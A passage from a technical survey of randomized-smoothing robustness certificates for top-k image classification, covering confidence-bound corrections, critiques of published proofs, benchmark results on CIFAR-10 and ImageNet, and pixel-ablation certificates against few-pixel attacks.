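| near tie for first place | beagle 35.1%, basset 34.9% | 1.9 million |

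With these numbers the test passes about half the time, and using about twice as many copies raises that to 90%. For the last photograph, nearly all of the 1.9 million copies go towards ordering two labels that are both in the set anyway. As with CERTIFY, we have to choose the number of copies in advance.

Near-ties for the most likely label are fairly uncommon on real pictures. Cohen and colleagues ran the top-1 version of the test on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. It abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

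Abstention can only become more frequent as k grows, because a picture that fails the top-1 test fails for every k, and each further place adds another test it could fail. Certified radii, however, grow with k. The contrast is greatest when all 100,000 votes go to "beagle". CERTIFY then returns its largest possible radius, but PREDICT abstains for k = 3 because second and third place are tied at zero votes. A label needs at least 11 votes to pass the test against a label with none.

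An attacker can also cause abstentions on purpose. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring two labels so close in probability that the system abstains most of the time, even though the true winner has not changed. With k labels, the attacker can target any of k pairs. In the original photograph, "beagle" provably stays in the true top three for perturbations up to about 0.5σ, but one of about 0.12σ could make "foxhound" and "bloodhound" nearly equally likely. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a minimum lead. To prevent PREDICT from abstaining, such a certificate would have to guarantee that each of the first k labels keeps a lead over the next.

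## Dividing the error probability among a thousand labels

PREDICT can run each of its tests at the full level α, but SimuEM, which bounds every label's probability separately, divides α by the number of labels. With α = 0.001 and ImageNet's 1,000 labels, each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million. This loosens the bounds slightly with 100,000 noisy copies and considerably with 1,000. We can avoid most of this loosening by naming the target label before looking at the votes, because the certificate then depends on only k + 1 of the bounds.

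### What the stricter level costs

The stricter level widens the margin between the observed share and the bound by only about half, from 3.09 to 4.75 standard errors, because extreme values of a Gaussian quickly become rare.

The beagle photograph, where "beagle" gets 40% of the votes, shows the effect at two sample sizes:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound at α | Lower bound at α/1000 | Difference |
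|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.3952 | 0.3926 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.3524 | 0.3278 | 0.0246 |

The margin grows by about the same proportion in both rows, but the standard error is ten times larger with 1,000 copies.

If SimuEM could run every bound at the full α, it would certify a top-three radius of 0.505σ instead of 0.497σ with 100,000 copies, so the correction reduces the radius by less than 2%. With 1,000 copies and the same vote shares, it would certify 0.368σ instead of 0.292σ, so the correction reduces the radius by about a fifth. BinoCP, which uses all of α on one bound, certifies 0.296σ from the same 1,000 votes, so the correction cancels everything SimuEM gains from counting the competitors' votes.

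The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so SimuEM needs about (4.75/3.09)² ≈ 2.4 times as many copies to match the margin of a single bound at level α. On CIFAR-10, with ten labels, the factor is about 1.4.

### Why k + 1 bounds are enough

Most of SimuEM's thousand bounds guard against harmless errors. Suppose a label has a true probability of 0.0002 and its upper bound is 0.0001. The bound is wrong, but the label is far from the top three, so the radius for "beagle" is still valid. The true radius depends only on the target's probability and those of the k strongest competitors, and we can certify a radius without knowing which competitors these are.

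The following proof is our own, but it relies on Jia and colleagues' Theorem 1. It assumes that we chose the target label without using the votes.

1. Let q_1 ≥ q_2 ≥ … be the competitors' true probabilities in descending order, and let j_1, j_2, … be the labels they belong to, with ties broken by any fixed rule. The votes have no influence on which labels these are.
2. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for the target and an upper bound for every competitor, each at level α/(k + 1).
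3. The target's bound and the bounds for j_1, …, j_k are k + 1 bounds, each of which fails with probability at most α/(k + 1). With probability at least 1 − α, they all hold.
4. If they do, then for any m from 1 to k, the labels j_1, …, j_m all have upper bounds of at least q_m. So at least m of the upper bounds are q_m or more, and the m-th largest upper bound is therefore at least q_m, whichever label it belongs to.
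5. The combined probability of S_t is q_{k−t+1} + … + q_k. By step 4, the sum of the upper bounds in the same positions is at least as large. The cap on the sum holds as before, and Theorem 1 then gives a valid radius.

The upper bound grows with the vote count, so the k largest upper bounds belong to the k competitors with the most votes, and we only have to calculate those. The only change to CERTIFY is to replace α/c with α/(k + 1). For k = 3, that is α/4 regardless of the number of labels.

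The radii for "beagle" are then:

| Votes | BinoCP | SimuEM, α/1000 | k + 1 bounds, α/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, shares as before | 0.409σ | 0.497σ | 0.503σ |
| 1,000, shares as before | 0.296σ | 0.292σ | 0.350σ |
| 100,000, all for "beagle" | 4.49σ | 4.31σ | 4.44σ |
| 1,000, all for "beagle" | 3.14σ | 2.88σ | 3.07σ |

On the same counts, the k + 1 bounds never give a smaller radius than SimuEM, because they are the same bounds at a less strict level. The gain is about 1% with 100,000 copies of the original photograph and 20% with 1,000. BinoCP still does better when the vote is unanimous, but by less than half as much as before.

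Certified top-k accuracy automatically meets the condition on the target, because it measures whether each test picture's true label stays in the top k, and the true label does not depend on the votes. A system that certifies its own predictions must first choose them using a separate sample, which can be small. If that sample leads to a poor choice of target, any certificate is still valid for that label, but CERTIFY will probably abstain.

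### Earlier two-way splits

For k = 1, the argument requires two bounds at α/2, one for the target and one for the competitor with the most votes. Several papers on the top-1 certificate split α in two in some form.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, give the target a share α′ of the error probability and the competitors the remaining α − α′. Their upper bound on the runner-up is the smallest p for which

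Σ P( a label of probability p gets n_i votes or fewer ) ≤ α − α′,

where the sum runs over all competitors i. This looks like a Bonferroni correction over 999 labels, but it costs far less. At any p close to the runner-up's share, a label with few votes contributes almost nothing to the sum. In the beagle photograph, a label with probability 0.30 has practically no chance of getting only 15,000 of 100,000 votes, so only "basset" counts. The bound is then almost the same as a Clopper-Pearson bound for "basset" alone at level α − α′. It becomes noticeably looser only when several competitors are nearly tied for second place.

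Their proof sketch sums error probabilities over all the competitors, but it calculates them from the observed counts, which are random. The argument above repairs this step without a sum. The bound is never below the true runner-up's own Clopper-Pearson bound at level α − α′, so it fails with probability at most α − α′.

A second problem, which is harder to repair, is that the T-CERTIFY algorithm tries ten values of α′, from 0.1α to α, and returns the largest radius. Each radius alone has an error probability of at most α, but the proof does not account for choosing among them after seeing the counts. Adding the worst cases gives an upper bound of 1.9α, by much the same argument as for keeping the better of BinoCP and SimuEM. Fixing α′ in advance removes the problem, and splitting α equally is reasonable because the bounds depend only weakly on the level.

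T-CERTIFY also abstains unless the target's lower bound exceeds one half, to be sure that the target is the winner. This rule is unnecessary for a target named in advance, because a positive radius already shows that the target's lower bound is above every competitor's upper bound. The rule also excludes the pictures for which a separate bound on the runner-up is most useful. Even so, Feng and colleagues found that T-CERTIFY gave higher certified accuracy than the one-probability certificate at every radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a bigger improvement when there was more noise. T-CERTIFY cannot do worse, since its last setting, α′ = α, gives the one-probability radius.

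Voráček also splits α between the winner and the runner-up, and bounds the competitor with the most votes. This competitor may not be the true runner-up, but it has at least as many votes, so its upper bound is at least as high and the certificate remains correct. This argument is step 4 of the proof above for k = 1. In a test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, using the second bound raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

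*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* takes both labels from a first sample and bounds each with error probability α/2. With 1,000 copies, that sample identifies a runner-up with enough confidence for only about 30% of pictures, and the rest get no separate bound on the runner-up. This may partly explain why the paper reports only minor gains. The guarantee also has a small gap, because the runner-up chosen from the first sample may be wrong with probability up to α, in addition to the α allotted to the bounds. Using the competitor with the most votes in the second sample avoids both problems.

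### The objection to α/2

Delattre and colleagues argue that earlier work, including Voráček's, splits the error probability incorrectly. They write that each bound must use α/c because α/2 leads to incorrect coverage. If this were true for a target named in advance, the proof for k + 1 bounds would have to contain a mistake.

They support the claim with a counterexample, which an appendix describes in words; the calculation is in the accompanying code. The appendix compares dividing α by the number of comparisons with not dividing it, but it gives no figures for α/2 and doesn't state how the target was chosen. In the main text, the target is the label with the highest lower bound, and the competitor is the label with the highest upper bound among the rest. Both choices use the same counts as the bounds.

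In that set-up, α/2 does give the wrong coverage. Suppose ten labels have probability 0.1 each, and we take 100,000 votes and bound whichever label gets the most. Each label's lower bound exceeds 0.1 in about one sample in 2,000. A label with more votes has a higher bound, so if any of the ten bounds exceeds 0.1, the bound for the label with the most votes does too. That bound therefore fails in about one sample in 200, which is ten times its stated level and five times α. For a target named in advance, the bound fails in only about one sample in 2,000.

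An interval can also fail without producing a wrong certificate. To give the leading label a positive top-1 radius in this example, its lower bound would have to exceed the upper bounds of all nine others, which happens in fewer than one sample in 10,000. So the example breaks the intervals without producing too many wrong certificates. The simple proof still fails when the target is chosen from the same counts used for the bounds, so that approach needs either stricter bounds or a better proof. Voráček's reasoning avoids this problem because it takes the winning label as given, but the problem does apply to the experiments of Feng and colleagues. Their algorithm draws separate samples to choose the target, but the experiments reused one set of noisy copies to choose the target and compute the bounds, which made the comparison between methods less variable.

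### Certifying all k predicted labels

So far only one label has needed a certificate. A system that reports "beagle", "basset" and "foxhound" may need a radius for each, with a probability of at most α that any of the three radii is wrong.

Certifying all k target labels together takes 2k + 1 bounds if a first sample was used to select them. Each target needs a lower bound. The targets also compete with each other, but the k strongest competitors of any label are among the k + 1 most probable labels overall, so k + 1 upper bounds are enough for all the targets. For k = 3, this gives seven bounds, each at level α/7. If each certificate only needs an error probability of at most α separately, we can keep the level α/4 and accept a probability of up to 3α that at least one of the three is wrong.

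Choosing the labels from the same counts makes the bounds looser, but PREDICT can limit this effect. PREDICT runs at level α/2, and the seven bounds divide the other α/2 equally, so each runs at α/14. If PREDICT returns a set, that set is the true top three except with probability α/2. The true top three do not depend on the votes, so the proof for labels named in advance applies to them. The method requires that PREDICT not abstain, which rules out photographs with a near tie anywhere in the first four places.

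Without PREDICT, any of the 1,000 labels could be a target, so all of them need valid lower bounds. Adding the k + 1 upper bounds gives 1,004 bounds in total. SimuEM's level of α/1000 is therefore about right for someone who picks targets freely after seeing the votes, but stricter than necessary for anyone else.

| Labels to certify, for k = 3 | Level of each bound | Margin in standard errors | Copies needed, relative to one bound at α |
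|---|---|---|---|
| one, named in advance | α/4 | 3.48 | 1.3 |
| three, named in advance | α/7 | 3.63 | 1.4 |
| the three that PREDICT returns | α/14 | 3.80 | 1.5 |
| any, chosen from the same counts | α/1004 | 4.75 | 2.4 |

Choosing the labels from a first sample is usually better than dividing the error probability among all thousand. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input for this, which adds 0.1% to a run of 100,000.

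### Sorting the labels into a few groups

Delattre and colleagues propose a different way to avoid dividing α by 1,000, which they call class partitioning. It is for the top-1 certificate and works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on a small first sample of noisy copies. The label with the most votes becomes the target.
2. Put the runner-up in a group of its own and all the remaining labels together in one large group.
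3. While the large group has more votes than the runner-up, take out its most frequent label and give that label its own group.
4. Draw a second, larger sample and count the votes for each group.
5. Calculate a lower bound for the target and an upper bound for every other group, dividing α by the number of groups, including the target's.
6. Use the largest upper bound as the bound on the runner-up's probability.

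The bounds are valid because the first sample fixes the groups before the second sample begins, and no label can be more probable than the group it belongs to. If the first sample for the beagle photograph has 100 copies and matches the usual shares, "basset" gets 30 votes and the large group also gets 30. The procedure stops there, with three groups at level α/3 instead of 1,000 labels at α/1000.

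They tested this on 500 ImageNet pictures and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with 100 copies of each in the first sample and 10,000 in the second. On ImageNet the procedure typically ended with three to five groups. Their curves of certified accuracy show that the method did about as well as bounding every label when the votes were widely spread, which was common with strong noise, and came close to bounding the target alone when the votes were concentrated. In between, it did better than both. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as expected, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many labels.

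For the same target and the same second sample, two bounds at α/2 always give a radius at least as large as class partitioning does. Class partitioning has at least three groups, so each of its bounds must hold at a stricter level. The strongest competitor also belongs to some group, and the bound on that group cannot be lower than the bound on the competitor alone. The first sample is still useful for choosing the target, but grouping the classes never increases the radius.

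Grouping would also need changes for larger k. In the beagle example, the large group contains "foxhound", "bloodhound" and all the rare labels, so it gives an upper bound of about 0.30 on the combined probability of "foxhound" and "bloodhound", which is actually 0.25. A top-three version would have to separate the three strongest competitors from the rest, which would create more groups than the k + 1 bounds that suffice.

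### Getting more from each sample

Voráček improves the bounds themselves instead of dividing α differently. He randomizes the Clopper-Pearson bound with a random weight W between 0 and 1. The ordinary lower bound uses the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one. Voráček multiplies the observed count's own share of that probability by W, so the randomized lower bound is never worse. He proves that no other valid interval rules out false values more often.

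The gain is small for large samples. If all 100,000 votes go to one label, the ordinary bound is α^(1/n) and the randomized one is (α/W)^(1/n). A typical draw of W = 0.5 adds less than 0.03σ to the radius. But if W is below α, the method rules out every probability below 1, and the radius becomes infinite. This happens in one unanimous vote in a thousand, and it is how the method uses the error probability that the ordinary bound leaves unused.

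Confidence sequences, which remain valid however often we look at the votes, save much more. Voráček gives two constructions. The simpler one recalculates a Clopper-Pearson interval each time the sample doubles, at levels α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α. In the other, a gambler bets on the next vote. For each candidate probability p, we set the odds so that the game is fair if p is the true value. If it is, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units, so we can reject p if the gambler reaches that amount. The stakes depend only on the votes so far, so we can test every value of p with the same run of bets.

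The saving at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, from 1,976 copies to 531, came from the betting sequence. Voráček also tested the other sequence and two larger radii, again against the method with a few fixed sample sizes, which divides α among them. The average numbers of copies were:

| Radius | Fixed sizes | Doubling sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
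| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

In this experiment, the "doubling" sequence recalculated whenever the sample had grown by 10%, rather than waiting for it to double. The numbers vary a good deal with the network. After retraining, the betting sequence needed 2,206 copies at radius 0.5, compared with 4,150 for the fixed sizes. Most of the saving comes from pictures far from the threshold, where a few votes are enough to decide. Certifying the largest possible radius still requires a large sample.

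In the betting construction, dividing α by a small number lengthens the game only slightly. To reject a value of p at level α, the gambler must turn 1 unit into 1,000. The gambler must reach 4,000 units at α/4 and a million at α/1000. Because the winnings grow roughly exponentially when p is wrong, the game takes about 20% longer at α/4 and twice as long at α/1000. For a top-three certificate, we could run one sequence per label at α/4 and use the three largest upper bounds at each moment. The proof for k + 1 bounds still applies, because the sequences for the target and the three truly strongest competitors are all valid at every moment with probability at least 1 − α.

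More recent work seeks larger gains, but its guarantees are less certain. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* puts a single bound on the gap between the top two labels instead of bounding each separately. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 58.2% to 61.4% at a radius of 2.5. The paper also reports 53.8% at every radius from 3.0 to 4.5, where separate bounds certify nothing. This is hard to believe, because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius, and separate bounds already come close to that limit.

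Lin and colleagues run the network only once, on the original picture. They use linear extrapolation to estimate how noise would change its internal features, turn the result into a probability distribution over the labels' probabilities, and sample from that distribution, which takes little compute. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The Clopper-Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, so the certificate also depends on how well that distribution matches the network's behaviour under noise.

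Jia and colleagues tested BinoCP and SimuEM for k above 1, but the experiments with T-CERTIFY, class partitioning, randomized bounds, confidence sequences and these two recent methods cover only the top label. The k + 1 bounds have been proved for every k but tested only in the worked examples here. Their advantage over SimuEM should be greatest with few samples and many labels, and would barely show in a benchmark at the usual 100,000 copies.

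## Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with Gaussian noise

Jia and colleagues tested the top-k certificate on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and ImageNet, which has a thousand. They used two networks that Cohen and colleagues had already trained on noisy images, a ResNet-110 (an image network with 110 layers) for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply if the classifier was trained only on clean images, because its outputs then fluctuate under noise.

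The default settings were k = 3, σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, with bounds from SimuEM. Jia and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

The metric is certified top-k accuracy, the share of test images whose true label has a certified radius of at least r. An image counts as a failure if CERTIFY abstains.

### Accuracy at radius 0.5

| k | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2% | 46.6% |
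| 2 | 58.8% | – |
| 3 | 67.2% | 57.8% |
| 5 | – | 62.8% |

On ImageNet, reporting five labels instead of one raises the certified share by 16 percentage points without retraining the network or drawing more noisy copies. The guarantee is weaker, because an attacker may still be able to push the true label from first place to fifth.

The CIFAR-10 figure for k = 3 is less impressive than it looks, because a base classifier that ignored the image and split its votes evenly among three fixed labels would get 30%. Each of those labels is correct for a tenth of the images and would have a certified radius of about 0.8. Doing the same with five labels on ImageNet would get 0.5%.

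A perturbation of radius 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, the same radius allows an even change of a third of a level per value.

As the radius grows, the gaps between the curves for different k shrink on CIFAR-10 but stay about the same on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues do not explain the difference.

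### The effects of σ and α

For k = 3, Jia and colleagues found the same compromise over σ as for the top label. With less noise, accuracy is higher when there is no attack but falls faster as the radius grows. *DiffSmooth* gives a full set of top-1 figures for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In *DiffSmooth* (2023), the certified accuracies with ordinary Gaussian smoothing are:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
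|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.4% | 48.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 56.8% | 45.2% | 37.0% | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 43.6% | 37.4% | 32.2% | 25.4% | 18.4% | 10.4% |

The zeros probably reflect the sample size rather than the network. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the certified top-1 radius is only 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and certified 19% of images at radius 2.0, but they list the best σ for that radius as 0.50. This must be a misprint for 1.00, for which accuracy with no attack was 44%, not 57%.

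The curves for different values of α almost overlapped, as Cohen and colleagues had also found for the top label. As with the Bonferroni correction, a smaller α widens the intervals only slightly. For the beagle photograph, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces SimuEM's bound on the probability of "beagle" by only about 0.0016.

### Two accounts of which interval is better

In Jia and colleagues' experiments, SimuEM did better at small radii and BinoCP did better at large ones. Delattre and colleagues compared the same two kinds of interval for the top label when they tested class partitioning on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies. They call SimuEM's intervals "Bonferroni" and BinoCP's "Pearson-Clopper". They write that, in their ImageNet figure, the Bonferroni intervals perform strongly at high perturbation levels and the Pearson-Clopper intervals at lower levels, which is the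 opposite of what Jia and colleagues found.

That sentence probably swaps the two names. Elsewhere in the paper, Delattre and colleagues write that bounding the labels separately works better when the top label's probability is low. At a fixed σ, a low probability means a small radius, so this agrees with Jia and colleagues' finding.

We can also calculate that SimuEM cannot beat BinoCP at the largest perturbations. With 10,000 noisy copies, one-sided bounds and σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a top-1 radius of 1.60 with BinoCP but 1.50 with SimuEM, so only BinoCP can certify anything between those radii.

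The slip may come from confusing the perturbation size with the noise level. Delattre and colleagues report in their appendix that the Bonferroni intervals do better when σ is large, because more noise spreads the votes over more labels. That result compares different values of σ, whereas the figure compares different radii at a single σ.

### From approximate to true accuracy

All these percentages are approximate certified accuracies, meaning the share of pictures for which CERTIFY returned a large enough radius. Each of those certificates had a small chance of being wrong. The true certified accuracy is the share of pictures whose true label actually stays in the top k.

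Let a_i be 1 if the true label of picture i stays in the top k under every perturbation shorter than r, and 0 if it does not. Let Y_i be 1 if CERTIFY returns a radius of at least r. The guarantee is then

P(Y_i = 1) ≤ α whenever a_i = 0.

The appendix of Jia and colleagues misprints this condition with a_i = 1, and the lemma it relies on has the same error. Taken literally, the misprinted condition would mean that CERTIFY almost never certifies a robust image. The error rate α applies to the images that are not robust.

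With the condition corrected, the bound follows in a few steps. Suppose a share A of the m test pictures is truly robust. At most, CERTIFY approves all of these and a fraction α of the rest, apart from random variation. The approximate accuracy Â is therefore at most A + α(1 − A) plus a term for that variation. Solving for A gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

A ≥ ( Â − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ) / (1 − α).

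The percentages in Jia and colleagues are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit a test set of 500 images, the number Cohen and colleagues used for ImageNet. With m = 500 and ρ = 0.001, the top-5 figure of 62.8% gives a guaranteed value of 61.8%.

Counting wrong certificates directly gives a slightly better bound. Among 500 pictures, the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5, and the probability of five or more is about 0.0002. So almost certainly, at least 310 of the 314 certified pictures are robust, which is 62.0% of the 500.

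The choice of test images matters more. With 500 images drawn at random, a figure near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The lower bound covers only wrong certificates on those images and does not account for how well they represent the rest of ImageNet.

### Newer models

The 2019 figures are now mainly of historical interest because base classifiers have become much better at labelling noisy images. The biggest change on ImageNet was adding a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2022. Sun and colleagues still build their base classifiers this way. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier.

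Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improve the classifier that follows the denoiser. The denoiser subtracts an estimate of the noise. Because this estimate is never exact, the denoised picture is the original plus σ times the estimation error, and the classifier may not have seen such pictures in training. For each training picture, they adjust the noise to make the classifier more likely to fail after denoising, then train the classifier on the result.

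Their top-1 figures for ImageNet are much higher than those from 2019:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, best σ | Denoiser, ordinary fine-tuning | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The last two columns come from 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of about four points. This makes the 74% hard to distinguish from the 71% that Carlini and colleagues reported at the same radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues compare their ImageNet results only with versions of Carlini and colleagues' method, so they do not establish that their own method is the best available.

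The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which lowers certified accuracy at large radii. With σ = 1.0 and the usual certificate based on one probability, a radius of 3.0 requires at least 9,997 of the 10,000 votes. A larger sample would probably certify more images at large radii.

On CIFAR-10, the improvement came partly from better training without a denoiser. Hedayatnia and colleagues list a top-1 accuracy of 63.4% at radius 0.5 for a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed classifier. Their method reaches 62.8% at that radius and outperforms the 2019 method at larger radii.

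Nobody appears to have published certified accuracies for k above 1 on diffusion-denoised models. A label that provably stays first also stays in the top five, so certified top-1 accuracy is a minimum for certified top-5 accuracy. On the 100 images that Hedayatnia and colleagues tested, certified top-5 accuracy at radius 0.5 would therefore be at least 74%, well above the 62.8% from 2019. Finding the actual figure would require only the vote counts for the true label and its competitors, with no new training.

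A best figure for 2026 is harder to name because several of the year's papers focus on how much computation is needed and use different settings. Zargarbashi and colleagues, for example, report 56.1% for an ordinary smoothed ResNet at a radius of only 0.14. A network with a different architecture, designed for direct verification in a single pass, had reached 35.0% at that radius.

High certified accuracy still comes with lower accuracy on clean images. In experiments by Hedayatnia and colleagues, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 to certify larger radii lowered clean accuracy from 79% to 68%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise describes smoothing as reducing accuracy on clean images while certifying only against small attacks.

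### The cost of computing a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, so researchers usually certify only a few hundred of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard test set. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the whole set with 100,000 noisy copies of each image would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. A diffusion denoiser adds to this time because every noisy copy must also pass through it. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

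The noisy copies are independent, so a system can divide them among its processors without changing the total amount of computation. Cullen and colleagues point out that this reduces the waiting time and requires only enough memory to hold the model.

Smaller samples are enough for small radii. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 70.1% of pictures at radius 0.14 with a smoothed ResNet, using 2,000 noisy copies of each picture and α = 0.05. With another certificate, whose guarantee holds only on average and not for any particular picture, they certified 56.1% using 51 copies, 50 of them to choose the label. This may be a sensible trade-off for a service that receives mostly harmless pictures.

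### What a certificate leaves out

A deployed system has no access to the true label, so some of its certificates are for wrong labels. In the smoothing experiment of Zargarbashi and colleagues, 70.1% of images received a certificate but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong label.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. This seems too strong. As they acknowledge, a certificate rules out a change of label if the user knows that an attacker cannot exceed the certified radius. In practice, however, users rarely know an attacker's limit.

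Current certified radii are also too small to cover every invisible change. Nobody would notice if each value of a 224 × 224 colour picture rose by one brightness level, but this perturbation has length 1.52, three times the radius in most headline figures. At radius 1.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of their pictures.

Some attacks do not perturb the input. Cullen and colleagues mention backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model during training, and model theft. They also warn that publishing certificates can help attackers, who learn that no picture within the certified radius changes the label and so know not to search there. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

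More broadly, Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection can improve security, but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. That depends on how users respond to certificates, which they say researchers still need to study.

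## Attacks that change a few pixels

An attacker under an ℓ0 limit may change up to r pixels of a picture to any colour. The defender does not know which ones. A changed pixel counts once, even if all three of its colour values change. Such an attack could be made on a physical object, for instance with a small sticker.

### Converting an ℓ2 radius

The Gaussian certificate covers some of these attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a black pixel white changes its three color values by 1 each, a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3 ≈ 1.73. Changing r pixels gives a perturbation of length at most √(3r), so a certified ℓ2 radius larger than √(3r) covers every attack that changes r pixels.

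The top-three radius for "beagle" was 0.260 at σ = 0.5, which is too small to cover a change to one pixel. With the same label probabilities, covering one pixel would take a σ above 3.3, and that much noise would obscure the picture. Covering five pixels requires a radius above 3.87. A ball of that radius also contains perturbations that change every value of a 224 × 224 picture by 2.5 brightness levels. The certificate must also hold for these perturbations, although an attacker limited to five pixels cannot make them.

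### Keeping some pixels and blanking the rest

Levine and Feizi (2019) designed a form of smoothing for this attacker in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. In each copy of the picture, randomized ablation keeps e of the d pixels, chosen uniformly at random, and blanks the others. The voting is the same as with Gaussian noise. An ImageNet picture has d = 50,176 pixels, so with e = 1,000 each copy shows about 2% of them.

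The base classifier must tell a blank pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi store each brightness value s together with 1 − s. Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a blank is (0, 0). They also tried filling the blanks with the average colour of the training pictures, which worked almost as well.

Lee and colleagues proposed a similar method in the same year, but replaced the dropped pixels with random values instead of blanking them, so the base classifier cannot tell which pixels are genuine. Levine and Feizi calculated that, for an ImageNet-sized picture with random content, keeping about a tenth of the values leaves about 116,000 bits of information about the original in a blanked copy and about 51,000 in a randomized copy.

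### How much r changed pixels can matter

If a copy shows none of the changed pixels, it looks the same with or without the attack, so the base classifier gives it the same label. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(d, e) equally likely choices of which pixels to keep, and C(d − r, e) of them avoid all r changed pixels. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is therefore

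ψ(r) = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e).

For ImageNet with e = 1,000, ψ is 0.020 for one changed pixel, 0.096 for five and 0.182 for ten. ψ does not depend on how much the pixels change.

No label's probability can rise or fall by more than ψ(r). The same limit applies to the combined probability of several labels, so two competitors can gain at most ψ(r) between them.

Jia, Wang and colleagues derive these bounds from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. In the worst case, the base classifier outputs the target label on every copy that the attack destroys and competing labels on every copy it creates. Levine and Feizi's counting argument, applied to sets of labels, gives the same bounds with less work. The lemma's worst case is still useful for showing that the radius is tight.

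### The top-k condition

After the attack, the target's probability is at least p_l − ψ(r), and the labels in S_t (the t weakest of the k strongest competitors) have at most p_{S_t} + ψ(r) between them. By the same averaging argument as for Gaussian noise, the target stays in the top-k set if

p_l − ψ(r) > min over t = 1, …, k of [ (p_{S_t} + ψ(r)) / t ].

This is Theorem 1 of Jia, Wang and colleagues. As before, one value of t is enough, so collecting the terms in ψ(r) gives

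ψ(r) < max over t = 1, …, k of [ (t·p_l − p_{S_t}) / (t + 1) ].

The right-hand side does not depend on r, so we calculate it once and find the largest whole number r that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose that a base classifier trained on ablated copies gives the beagle photograph the same label probabilities as before. For k = 3 and e = 1,000, the limits are:

| t | Competitors in S_t | Limit on ψ(r) | Changed pixels |
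|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bloodhound | 0.150 | 8 |
| 2 | foxhound, bloodhound | 0.183 | 10 |
| 3 | basset, foxhound, bloodhound | 0.163 | 8 |

"Beagle" therefore stays in the top three whichever ten pixels the attacker changes. The certificate does not cover eleven pixels because ψ(11) is 0.199, which is too large. For k = 1, the limit is (0.40 − 0.30)/2 = 0.05, so the certificate covers only two pixels.

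If we know only the target's probability, the condition becomes ψ(r) < p_l − 1/(k + 1). For "beagle" this gives a radius of eight pixels. If we replace the exact probabilities with SimuEM's bounds from 100,000 copies, the limit in the full condition falls from 0.183 to 0.175, and the radius falls from ten pixels to nine.

### How many pixels to keep

Under ablation, the radius is bounded even if every copy gets the target label, because the condition still requires ψ(r) < k/(k + 1). With e = 1,000 on ImageNet, this allows at most 34 changed pixels for k = 1 and 68 for k = 3. Under Gaussian noise, the radius grows without limit as the target's probability approaches 1.

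Keeping fewer pixels raises this ceiling but makes the copies harder to classify. Levine and Feizi measured the effect for the top label on 400 ImageNet pictures. The last column is calculated from the condition for their sample size, and the other figures are theirs:

| Pixels kept | Accuracy with no attack | Median certificate, all pictures | Median, correctly labelled pictures | Highest possible |
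|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

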